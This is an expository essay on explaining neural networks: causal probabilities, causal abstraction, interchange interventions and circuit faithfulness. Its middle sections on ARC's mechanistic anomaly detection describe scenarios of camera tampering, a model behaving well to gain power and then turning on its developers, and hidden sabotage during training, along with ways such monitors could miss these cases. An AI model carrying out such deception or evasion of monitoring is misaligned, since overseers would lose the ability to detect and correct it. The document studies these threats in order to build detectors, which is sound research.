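Precision and recall record what goes together, which is why the coin does so well in training. Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation, which he set out in a paper of 1999, replace these with questions about interventions. For a cause *X* with an actual value *x* and an alternative *x*′, and an effect *Y* that either occurs (1) or does not (0):

PN = P(*Y* would be 0 under *X* ← *x*′ | *X* = *x*, *Y* = 1)

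PS = P(*Y* would be 1 under *X* ← *x* | *X* = *x*′, *Y* = 0)

PN, the probability of necessity, concerns cases in which both the cause and the effect occurred. It is the probability that the effect would have failed to occur without the cause. PS, the probability of sufficiency, concerns cases in which neither occurred, and is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect. For the game agent's move to the right:

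| Cause | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| coin on the right | 0 | 0 |
| path open | 1 | 1/2 |
| enemy far | 1 | 1/2 |
| path open and enemy far | 1 | 1 |

These values are the same in training and in deployment. The coin scores 0 even in the training levels, because moving it by hand never changes the agent's move. This is a large advantage over precision and recall, but the values still depend on the range of cases. If enemies were near in nine levels out of ten, opening a blocked path would produce a move to the right only one time in ten, and the PS of an open path would fall from 1/2 to 1/10.

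PN is difficult to apply to a very specific cause, such as "coin right, path open, enemy far", because we have to say what would have been the case instead. The agent still moves right in one of the seven other states, the one that differs only in the position of the coin. If we treat all seven as equally likely alternatives, PN is 6/7. If we consider only moving the coin, it is 0, and if we consider only bringing an enemy near, it is 1. PN therefore depends on which contrast we choose as *x*′, and it is no more objective than that choice.

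In medicine and the social sciences, PN and PS are hard to measure even with a perfect experiment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Comparing averages has the same limitation in the coin example, where the deployed agent moves right in a quarter of the levels with the coin on the right and in a quarter of those with the coin on the left. Those rates are compatible with a PN of 0, but also with a PN of 1, since an agent that ran towards the coin in some levels and away from it in others could produce the same averages. With a neural network, we can measure PN and PS directly by running the same level twice and changing only the coin. If the network is a language model that picks its words partly at random, we also have to hold the random choices fixed.

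### What the asker does not know

None of these scores takes account of what anyone already knows. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation makes this the central point. It starts from the set of situations that the asker considers possible. In the version in Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016), *X* = *x* explains an outcome φ for that person if four conditions hold:

1. Wherever *X* = *x* and φ both hold in those situations, some part of *X* = *x* is part of an actual cause of φ, and in every situation the asker considers possible, setting *X* to *x* would bring φ about.
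2. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first condition.
3. The asker considers it possible that *X* = *x* and φ both hold.
4. The asker also considers it possible that φ occurred without *X* = *x*. Otherwise the explanation would be something they already knew.

In the version of the network with a main unit *A* and a backup unit *B*, a technician sees the agent move right. The technician knows that the state was safe and the backup was working, but not whether a colleague had disabled *A* for this run. "The state was safe" explains nothing to the technician, who already knew it. "*A* was on" meets all four conditions, but it would not be an explanation if the technician already knew that *A* was on.

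A player who knows the agent's rule and sees the agent move right can work out that the path was open and the enemy far away, so by this definition, citing those facts does not explain the move to that player. Someone else may see the whole screen but not know whether the policy follows the path or the coin. Because people can lack this kind of knowledge, Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include causal information, such as "moving the coin would not have changed the move", alongside facts about the case. Whether a general rule or a single detail is informative therefore depends on what the person already knows.

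They also define partial explanations, which have a degree of goodness. In one of their examples, a woman named Victoria has a tan, which her holiday in the Canary Islands explains if it was sunny there. For someone unsure about the weather, "she went to the Canary Islands" is therefore a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that person assigns, given that she went, to the situations in which it explains the tan. This resembles precision, but it uses the asker's own beliefs instead of a sample of cases, so a badly informed asker can give a poor explanation a high score.

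### Whether a new case happens for the same reason

All of these measures apply to explanations already written in terms people understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, wants to compare reasons without first putting them in such terms. Once we know why a model behaves as it does in training, ARC wants to determine whether, when the model produces the same output on a new input, it does so for the same reason.

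ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and in every training case where they show the diamond, the diamond is really there. Later, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond after a proposed plan is carried out. This prediction might be true because the diamond will be safe, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The model outputs the same picture either way, so no rule about outputs can distinguish the two cases.

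ARC proposes finding an explanation π of why the model so often predicts a picture of the diamond in training, then checking whether π also accounts for the prediction on the new input. Part of π might be that the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but π no longer accounts for it.

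π would be a heuristic explanation, because ARC does not expect to be able to prove that a large network will behave in a certain way. A heuristic explanation is an argument that estimates the network's behaviour from its weights and some facts about its inputs, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the game agent, we could note that the path is open in half of the levels and the enemy is far away in half, assume that the two are independent, and estimate that the agent moves right in a quarter of the levels. If someone then pointed out that the level generator tends to put enemies beside open paths, we would revise the estimate, whereas a proof could not be overturned in this way. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, there is further structure to discover that would correct it.

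π can easily be too broad. The model has to be able to predict what tampered cameras would show, and a full explanation of why it predicts pictures of diamonds may well include that ability. Such an explanation fits the training data perfectly but also accounts for the theft, so nothing would look abnormal. Long disjunctions raise the same problem in the philosophy of explanation. Here the problem has practical consequences, because an explanation like "the diamond was there, or somebody faked the picture" covers every case and so can't be used to detect tampering.

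ARC's answer is to test parts of π as well as the whole. Suppose that bad reasons such as tampering account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour in training. Any part of π that still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good reasons. If even one such part fails to explain the new case, the test raises an alarm. In terms of the earlier measures, it looks at every sub-explanation whose recall in training is at least 1 − ε. Some invented numbers show how this works:

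| Why the cameras show the diamond | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| nobody tried to steal it | 95% |
| the defences stopped a thief | 4.9% |
| somebody tampered with the cameras | 0.1% |

With ε at 1 per cent, we can leave out tampering, because the other two reasons explain 99.9 per cent of the cases. A new case of tampering therefore sets off the alarm. We can't leave out the stopped thieves, because that would reduce the total to 95.1 per cent, so a successful defence doesn't set off the alarm. But if stopped thieves made up only 0.5 per cent of the training cases, we could leave them out too, and a successful defence would also set off the alarm. Lowering ε to 0.2 per cent would solve this. Lowering ε would not help if training contained no attempted thefts, and ARC regards this as the more serious kind of false alarm.

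The test also depends on what counts as a part. ARC says that choosing parts should resemble picking terms from a sum and must not allow arbitrary selections of individual cases. Otherwise we could always construct a part that explains everything except the new input, and every input would set off the alarm. The result therefore depends on a prior decision about which ways of dividing up the causes are legitimate, as in Franklin-Hall's objection to interventionism.

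To allow for new but honest defences, ARC suggests using two sensors, for example a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether no thief came or the defences stopped one, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. A thief who fakes the readings has to deal with each sensor separately. ARC would therefore look for a sub-explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement in training and for each reading on the new input, but not for their agreement on the new input. Such a sub-explanation exists after tampering, so the test raises an alarm. An honest defence raises no alarm because each reading depends on the diamond's safety, which also explains why the readings agree.

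All this assumes that different mechanisms can be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a possible hard case from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a random smaller number *a* and testing whether *a*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by *n*. Primes pass for every choice of *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. Between 2 and 1,000 there are 168 primes and one Carmichael number, 561. "It is prime" therefore explains 168 of the 169 numbers that always pass, with a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 99.4 per cent, but it is wrong for 561. Mathematicians have other fast tests that identify these exceptions. It is an open question whether two mechanisms inside a neural network can always be distinguished efficiently.

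### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked on these problems at ARC, doubts the whole approach. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a thief attacking the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which no training case contained. The AI protecting the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary would group this case with the usual reasons but exclude camera tampering. He reports that his former colleagues also expect some false alarms from strange but harmless events, while he fears that a slightly different drill would be enough to cause one. He says the disagreement is hard to state because nobody has an algorithm to argue about.

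His other main objection concerns a model that behaves well only to gain power later. If we describe its reasons narrowly, any unusual event will set off the alarm. If we describe them broadly, the model is acting for the same reason as before even when it turns against its developers, because the action still serves its long-term aim. Both descriptions are equally true of the model, but only the narrow one implies that something has changed.

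One reply is to use the test over sub-explanations. In training, the model considers whether to behave well or to betray its developers and always decides to behave well. We can replace this decision with the constant answer "behave well" and still explain everything the model did in training. The resulting sub-explanation does not cover the betrayal, so the test would raise an alarm even though the broader explanation does cover it. This reply is useful because we need not choose between the narrow and the broad description, but it relies on the decision having been the same almost every time. Matolcsi points out that such a model might already have done small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. If these made up more than ε of the behaviour, the sub-explanation with the constant answer would no longer explain enough.

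False alarms are also less damaging when it is practical to investigate them. ARC notes that if the aim is to catch a model that turns against its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and examine it more closely. How much this helps depends on whether the alarm sounds once a month or every few minutes, and Matolcsi and his former colleagues could not settle that question.

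Matolcsi also has doubts about a later version of the two-sensor idea, which removes parts of a plan and checks whether the predicted readings become inconsistent. If a plan fakes two cameras, removing half of it would leave them showing different pictures, whereas removing half of an honest plan would normally lead to a theft that both cameras show. Matolcsi considers this clever but sees little connection with heuristic explanations. He adds that an AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of its own actions might then leave the job undone or fully done, rather than half done. And if a thief attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions lets the thief fake one camera but not the other, so the honest plan looks like tampering. He reports that ARC accepts this last point and has no solution to it.

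Matolcsi argues that the problem becomes clearer but no easier if we try to avoid defining an unusual reason by comparing a fast, untrusted model with a slow, trusted one and calling any disagreement an anomaly. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of the game, but he cannot imagine matching the program's activations to the steps of the search well enough to predict when the program will deliberately play badly.

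### Where the problem stands

Attempts to detect anomalies in real networks use simpler methods than ARC's. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on language models with deliberately introduced quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they think the methods may be useful when little is at stake. These detectors look for unusual internal activity without trying to explain it, so their failures do not refute ARC's proposal, but they do suggest that an unusual reason will not reliably stand out without an explanation of the usual one.

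ARC has shifted to the more basic problem of finding explanations at all. In a recent overview, it lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and acknowledges that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes a plan to explain how models behave in training and use the explanations to predict how they will behave elsewhere. The plan assumes that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely, and that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour, to which the director gives less than even odds. The director estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time.

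This newer work measures an explanation's quality differently. ARC's *Competing with sampling* treats π as whatever structural understanding allows an estimator to predict a network's average output over a range of inputs. It compares the estimator with sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an estimate of this kind that is more accurate than sampling for simple networks with wide layers, and is made without running the network. However, those networks had random weights, so π did not have to describe anything learned in training, as it would for a trained network.

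A correct average would also be weak evidence by itself. "Path open, enemy far" and "coin right, enemy far" both correctly predict that the game agent will move right in a quarter of the deployment levels. To distinguish them, an estimator would have to predict narrower quantities, such as how often the agent moves right when the coin is on the right and the path is blocked.

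## Whether a high-level account is true of the network

An account can be right about every output of a network and still be wrong about the computation that produces them. Suppose two networks each add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Both have two hidden units, *u* and *v*, and output *u* + *v*. In the left-first network, *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *z*. In the right-first network, *u* = *x* and *v* = *y* + *z*. "It adds the first two numbers and then the third" fits every output of both networks but describes the computation in only the left-first one. The difference matters if a hidden unit fails. If *v* gets stuck at zero, the left-first network outputs *x* + *y*, while the right-first network outputs only *x*.

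We can't detect this kind of error with precision, recall or the probabilities of causation if we apply them only to inputs and outputs. To find it, we have to intervene on the hidden units and compare the results with what the proposed algorithm predicts. The theory behind such comparisons is called causal abstraction.

### Causal abstraction

We begin by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The low-level model *L* is the network, and its variables are the activations of its units. The high-level model *H* is the algorithm, and its variables are quantities such as "the sum so far". A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the basic condition.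 For every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)),

where Run gives the values that a model's variables take once it has finished computing. In words, we can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and let the algorithm run. Both routes must lead to the same state. Every state of the algorithm, and every intervention on it, must also have a counterpart in the network, so the algorithm can't contain steps that correspond to nothing.

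Researchers usually also require each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of units in the network, and call the result a constructive abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For the game agent, we could leave out the clouds, merge all the pixels that show an enemy into the variable "enemy", and merge distances of seven and twelve squares into the value "far".

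### Swapping values between two inputs

Nobody can test every possible intervention on a large network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) rely on one type, the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but gives part of it the value it would have had on another (the source). Their example is adding three numbers, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

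To test whether *u* holds *x* + *y*, we run the network on the source and record the value of *u*. Then we run it on the base, but replace *u* with the recorded value and leave *v* alone. We do the same to the algorithm. Its sum so far is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, and adding the 3 from the base gives 12.

| | Left-first network | Right-first network |
|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* on the base (1, 2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
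| ordinary output on the base | 6 | 6 |
| *u* on the source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 4 |
| output on the base with *u* replaced | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| output that the algorithm predicts | 12 | 12 |

The left-first network passes and the right-first network fails, although their ordinary outputs are the same. But a single pair of inputs can mislead us. If we had guessed that *v* holds *x* + *y* in the right-first network, replacing *v* would have given 1 + 11 = 12, which agrees with the algorithm by coincidence. We therefore repeat the test on many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

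IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (pairs tested).

With whole numbers from 0 to 9 and all pairs of inputs equally likely, the left-first network has an IIA of 1. The right-first network's output matches the account's only when both inputs have the same *y*, so its IIA is 0.1. The wrong guess about *v* has an IIA of just under 0.07.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the IIA is 1 on all pairs for *u*, and also 1 for *v* as the place where the network keeps *z*. This is stronger evidence than we get from a probe, such as the second network that Hupkes and colleagues trained to find a running total. A probe can find information that the first network stores but never uses, whereas a swap changes the output only if the network uses what we replaced.

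The interchange test uses only values that some input produces, so it doesn't cover the damaged enemy detector that made the multiplying and subtracting game agents behave differently. Both agents therefore pass the test as implementations of "move right if the path is open and no enemy is near".

A network may spread a quantity across several units. Suppose *u* = *x* + *y* + 3*z* and *v* = *x* + *y* − *z*, and the output is half of *u* + *v*. On the same two inputs as before, replacing *u* alone gives an output of 13.5 and replacing *v* alone gives 7.5, so neither unit holds *x* + *y*. But (*u* + 3*v*)/4 always equals *x* + *y*, and (*u* − *v*)/4 always equals *z*. If we set the first combination to 9, keep the second at 3 and convert back to *u* and *v*, we get 18 and 6, and the output is 12. Researchers call this a distributed interchange intervention. For large networks, they use distributed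 alignment search, which learns which combinations to swap.

### Accounts that pass because they claim little

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this method to the language model GPT-2 small. They trained it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors, then tested seven accounts of what each of its twelve layers represents. In three of the accounts, the layer holds one of the numbers on its own. In another three it holds the sum of two of them, and in the last it holds the sum of all three.

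The accounts with separate numbers were accurate up to layer 4, and only the account with the complete sum was accurate at layer 11. Between those layers, the best partial accounts were "*x* + *y*" and "*z* by itself", probably because the model can use *x* but not *z* when it processes *y*. Neither was fully accurate, and the model appeared to represent different quantities for different inputs.

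The complete sum had an IIA of 1 at every layer, even where the numbers were still separate. If we replace all the information in a layer that affects the answer with the source's, the network will output the source's total whether or not it has added anything by that layer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this account trivial. It holds for any layer that carries enough information for the answer. An account with more structure has more ways to be wrong, so if we chose by IIA alone, we would tend to choose the least informative account.

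Their solution is to combine several algorithms, so that one input might fall under "*x* + *y* first", another under "*y* + *z* first", and a third under no account of the intermediate steps. They define the strength of the hypothesis as how many inputs receive an account with some internal structure. On arithmetic and on a logic task, combined models were stronger than single ones at every level of accuracy. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more strength. Because strength counts inputs, describing the computation on each input in more detail doesn't make an account stronger.

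### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Distributed alignment search considers only linear combinations of activations, such as (*u* + 3*v*)/4. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

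- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations leads to it.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The right-first network fails the second condition because (4, 5, 6) and (4, 6, 5) both give *u* = 4 and *v* = 11. Large language models probably come much closer to meeting it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet it before training if we ignore rounding.

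Roughly, the theorem holds because the input can be identified from the activations if every input produces different ones. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover any quantity the algorithm needs, whether or not the network ever computed it. To carry out a swap, the map can produce whichever activations make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof covers interchange interventions and similar ones, which use only values that some input can produce in the model.

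The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a network receives four items and has to decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. In another, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm for the second task works out the order of the names, then picks the first or second name accordingly. For the non-linear maps, the researchers trained reversible neural networks of various sizes.

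| Network | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| small network trained on the matching task | linear | IIA falls substantially in the third layer |
| the same network | non-linear | IIA close to 1 in every layer |
| small network with random weights | the most complex non-linear map tried | IIA over 0.8 |
| Pythia language models with random weights | non-linear | IIA of 1, or close to it |
| Pythia model with 410 million parameters, during training | linear | IIA approaches 1 only by the end of training |

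The results for random weights are the most damaging, because a network that has learned nothing isn't carrying out an algorithm for working out who received the mango, so the alignment must come from the map. Two small Pythia models that failed the naming task even after training could also be aligned with the algorithm. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence unless we know how much of it the map could have produced by itself. A useful check is to fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores.

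Sutter and colleagues also found limits to what the complicated maps could do. For a third matching-task algorithm, which copies the first item before comparing anything, IIA stayed near 0.5 with every type of map. They attribute this to the maps still being too simple, so a map that exists in theory can be hard to find. In another experiment, IIA was low when a map was tested on names it hadn't been trained on. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model's activations.

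An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and this has some support. The linear map's score on the naming task rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation. But researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues also admit that they can't give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task. Simple maps may miss what the network represents, while complicated ones can find almost anything, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

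Restricting the maps also doesn't help us choose between levels. For the left-first network, "it outputs the sum" and "it adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z*" both pass without any complicated map.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even with strict maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or we can check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations of this kind.

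They used two search strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed, and then worked out which logical step each of its neurons could be computing. An interpretation counts as valid if translating the activations and then applying the logical step gives the same result as running the network and then translating. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons where swapping activations has exactly the effects the algorithm predicts.

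| Search | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| circuit first | 85 circuits with no errors, and an average of 535.8 valid interpretations of each |
| algorithm first | 159 perfect ways of locating an algorithm in the network, with both of the algorithms they tried among them |

The first strategy produced 45,543 explanations and the second produced 159, and most of them were incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses could ignore many of the differences in location. But the second strategy found perfect matches (an IIA of 1) for two different algorithms.

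When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

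These networks are tiny, and real language models may allow fewer rival explanations because they have to perform so many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone would have to demonstrate it. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Two algorithms might both pass if the right-first network had a spare unit. Suppose its hidden units are *a* = *x*, *b* = *y* + *z* and *c* = *y* − *z*, and the output is still *a* + *b*, which does not depend on *c*. "It adds *y* and *z* first" passes, with *b* as the sum so far. But *a* + (*b* + *c*)/2 always equals *x* + *y*, and (*b* − *c*)/2 always equals *z*. If we swap these combinations instead, "it adds *x* and *y* first" also passes on every pair of inputs. The map is linear, so a ban on non-linear maps would not exclude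 the second account.

The second account passes only because *c* preserves information that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues similarly warned that distributed interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found in this way still lets us predict and control the network. That is true of the network with the spare unit, whose output we can change exactly as the left-first algorithm predicts if we calculate new values for both *b* and *c*.

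But if we delete *c*, none of the outputs change and the right-first account passes as before. The left-first account now fails under any map, because (4, 5, 6) and (4, 6, 5) give *a* and *b* the same values but have different values of *x* + *y*. The right-first account is therefore more stable, in Woodward's sense, under a change that makes no difference to the network's behaviour. A reasonable further test, then, is to remove whatever the output doesn't depend on and see which accounts still pass. This resembles a preference for the smallest circuit, though, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They also object that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

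### Requiring an account to predict new cases

The theorem has a precedent in philosophy. Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a program whenever we can map its states onto the program's states, then almost any physical system implements almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match those in the program. Sutter and colleagues' result is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because their maps preserve causal relations, at least under interchange interventions.

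Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result and still defend causal abstraction. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can use a permitted translation to redescribe the network in new variables, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network. If every translation is permitted, a suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this because each translation would in principle show how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such implementation explains much.

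They use the matching task to illustrate the problem. Suppose one unit records whether the first two items match, and another directly records the final answer. No unit records whether the last two items match, but we can work this out by comparing the two. The network therefore counts as implementing the step-by-step algorithm. But to make it act as if the first two items differed, we would have to fix one unit and also change how the network computes the other. Most people would hesitate to say that such a network follows the step-by-step algorithm.

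Geiger, Harding and Icard think this hesitation reflects what we want from explanations. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and want to know what it will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training. If a child has learned the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, we expect the child to manage it with arrows too. An account of a network should likewise use variables that take the right values on inputs outside the sample. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to find such variables, and whose findings helped to predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

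An interchange experiment that uses only training inputs can support a false explanation as strongly as the training record does. Suppose someone proposes that the game agent checks for the coin and the enemy, and identifies "coin to the right" with the unit that actually detects an open path. The coin and the path always match in training, so every swap between training levels gives the result this account predicts, and its IIA is 1. In the deployment levels, its IIA falls to 0.75.

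Requiring a map to predict new cases helps rule out maps that fit only the examples used to find them. Researchers can fit a map on one set of inputs and measure how well it predicts a very different set. The requirement is less useful when two accounts predict equally well. For example, "it outputs the sum" and "it adds *x* and *y* first" will both be right about numbers that the left-first network has never seen. They differ only if we also ask what happens when somebody damages a unit or trains the network further. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the appropriate restrictions may depend on the kind of system, the task and our aims, so they don't offer a general rule for choosing a level.

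### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way. They try to answer it without first describing how either one works. They hold that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

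To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't belong to the circuit for the task. These variants should share the original's interpretation. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, and ask whether a network is more similar to its own variant than to the rival network. Each of *n* rounds makes this comparison once from each side. If *s* is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as similar as the rival, their score is

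congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the two networks work the same way, each comparison is like a coin toss, so *s* is about *n* and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

They first tried this on networks whose workings they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they built 100 networks that worked in the same way. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score seems to reflect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

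They then compared language models on a naming task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of many sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task. They aren't sure why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

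This makes some progress on Trott's question of what it means for an explanation to hold across models. But the method requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits can pass the same tests. Choosing a different circuit would produce different variants and perhaps a different conclusion.

The theory behind the method also assumes that a level of description has already been chosen. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence has no clear meaning without one. The multiplying and subtracting game agents are equivalent when described by the path and the enemy, but not when described by their arithmetic.

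However, the theory does include a measure of how general an interpretation is across networks, called interpretive compression, which is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. If the interpretation is just the whole network, it has one implementation and zero compression. If it doesn't specify the internal steps, any circuit with the right behaviour implements it, and compression is as high as it can be. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations limit how much two interpretations can differ, but the limit becomes looser as compression increases. Their comparison is therefore most informative for fairly specific interpretations. They don't say how much compression is best, so we can use the measure to judge whether one passing account is more general than another, but not whether we should prefer it.

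We may not need to choose between accounts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real. Williams and colleagues think researchers should treat decompositions of a network the same way, and judge them by how well they help us understand, predict and intervene on it. This is persuasive when the accounts are compatible. For example, "it outputs the sum" and "it adds *x* and *y* first" are both true of the left-first network, just as Marr's levels can all apply to one system.

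It is less persuasive when the competing accounts are at the same level. If in one account the network adds *x* and *y* first, and in another it adds *y* and *z* first, these are different answers to the same question. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their own results, because they kept the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplification fixed when they counted incompatible explanations. A researcher with two such accounts can look for an intervention that separates them, as deleting the spare unit does. If no intervention can, the researcher may have to accept that the evidence doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses.

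## Whether circuit and feature explanations hold beyond the cases studied

Researchers usually find an explanation of a network by studying a small set of prompts, and it may fail on other prompts, after further training or in a larger model. The evidence on this is best for circuits. The most studied circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John's name occurs twice. Others use this to steer the last heads, known as name movers, away from "John", and the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

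### Finding and scoring a circuit

To find the parts involved, researchers write a corrupted version of the sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". They then perform an interchange intervention on one component at a time, replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted sentence, and measure how far the output moves towards "John". Researchers call this patching when the aim is to rank components by importance, as it is here. They can also ablate a component, which means removing its contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many sentences.

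Patching every connection between components takes a long time, so most of the studies below estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the output. The connections with the largest estimated effects make up the circuit.

To score the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. If *D* is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one, then

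faithfulness = 100% × *D*(circuit alone) / *D*(whole model).

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 per cent for faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score in several reasonable ways and got very different results.

Some of the choices they varied change what the circuit explains. If we ablate with zeros, the circuit has to include both what makes the model predict a name and what selects the right one, so it explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than any other word. If we ablate with averages over similar sentences, the model still has the information that a name comes next, because it is the same in all of them. The circuit then only has to select the right name, so it explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John".

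Miller and colleagues showed this on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were not in doubt. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of them. But the supposedly true circuits contained the connections that matter when activations are replaced with zeros, whereas the methods had substituted activations from other inputs. When both used the same type of replacement, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

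Other choices are harder to defend as different questions. Suppose we test a circuit on two prompts:

| | *D*(whole model) | *D*(circuit alone) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| first prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| second prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

If we average the differences first and then divide, the circuit scores 3.5/4.1, or 85 per cent. If we average the two percentages instead, it scores about 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit also scores higher if we ablate individual connections instead of whole heads. Ablating connections fits their hypothesis better, because they described the circuit as a set of connections, but the typical score is then well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's preference for the right name is stronger than the whole model's,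 because the circuit leaves out something that works against that preference.

### Other prompts

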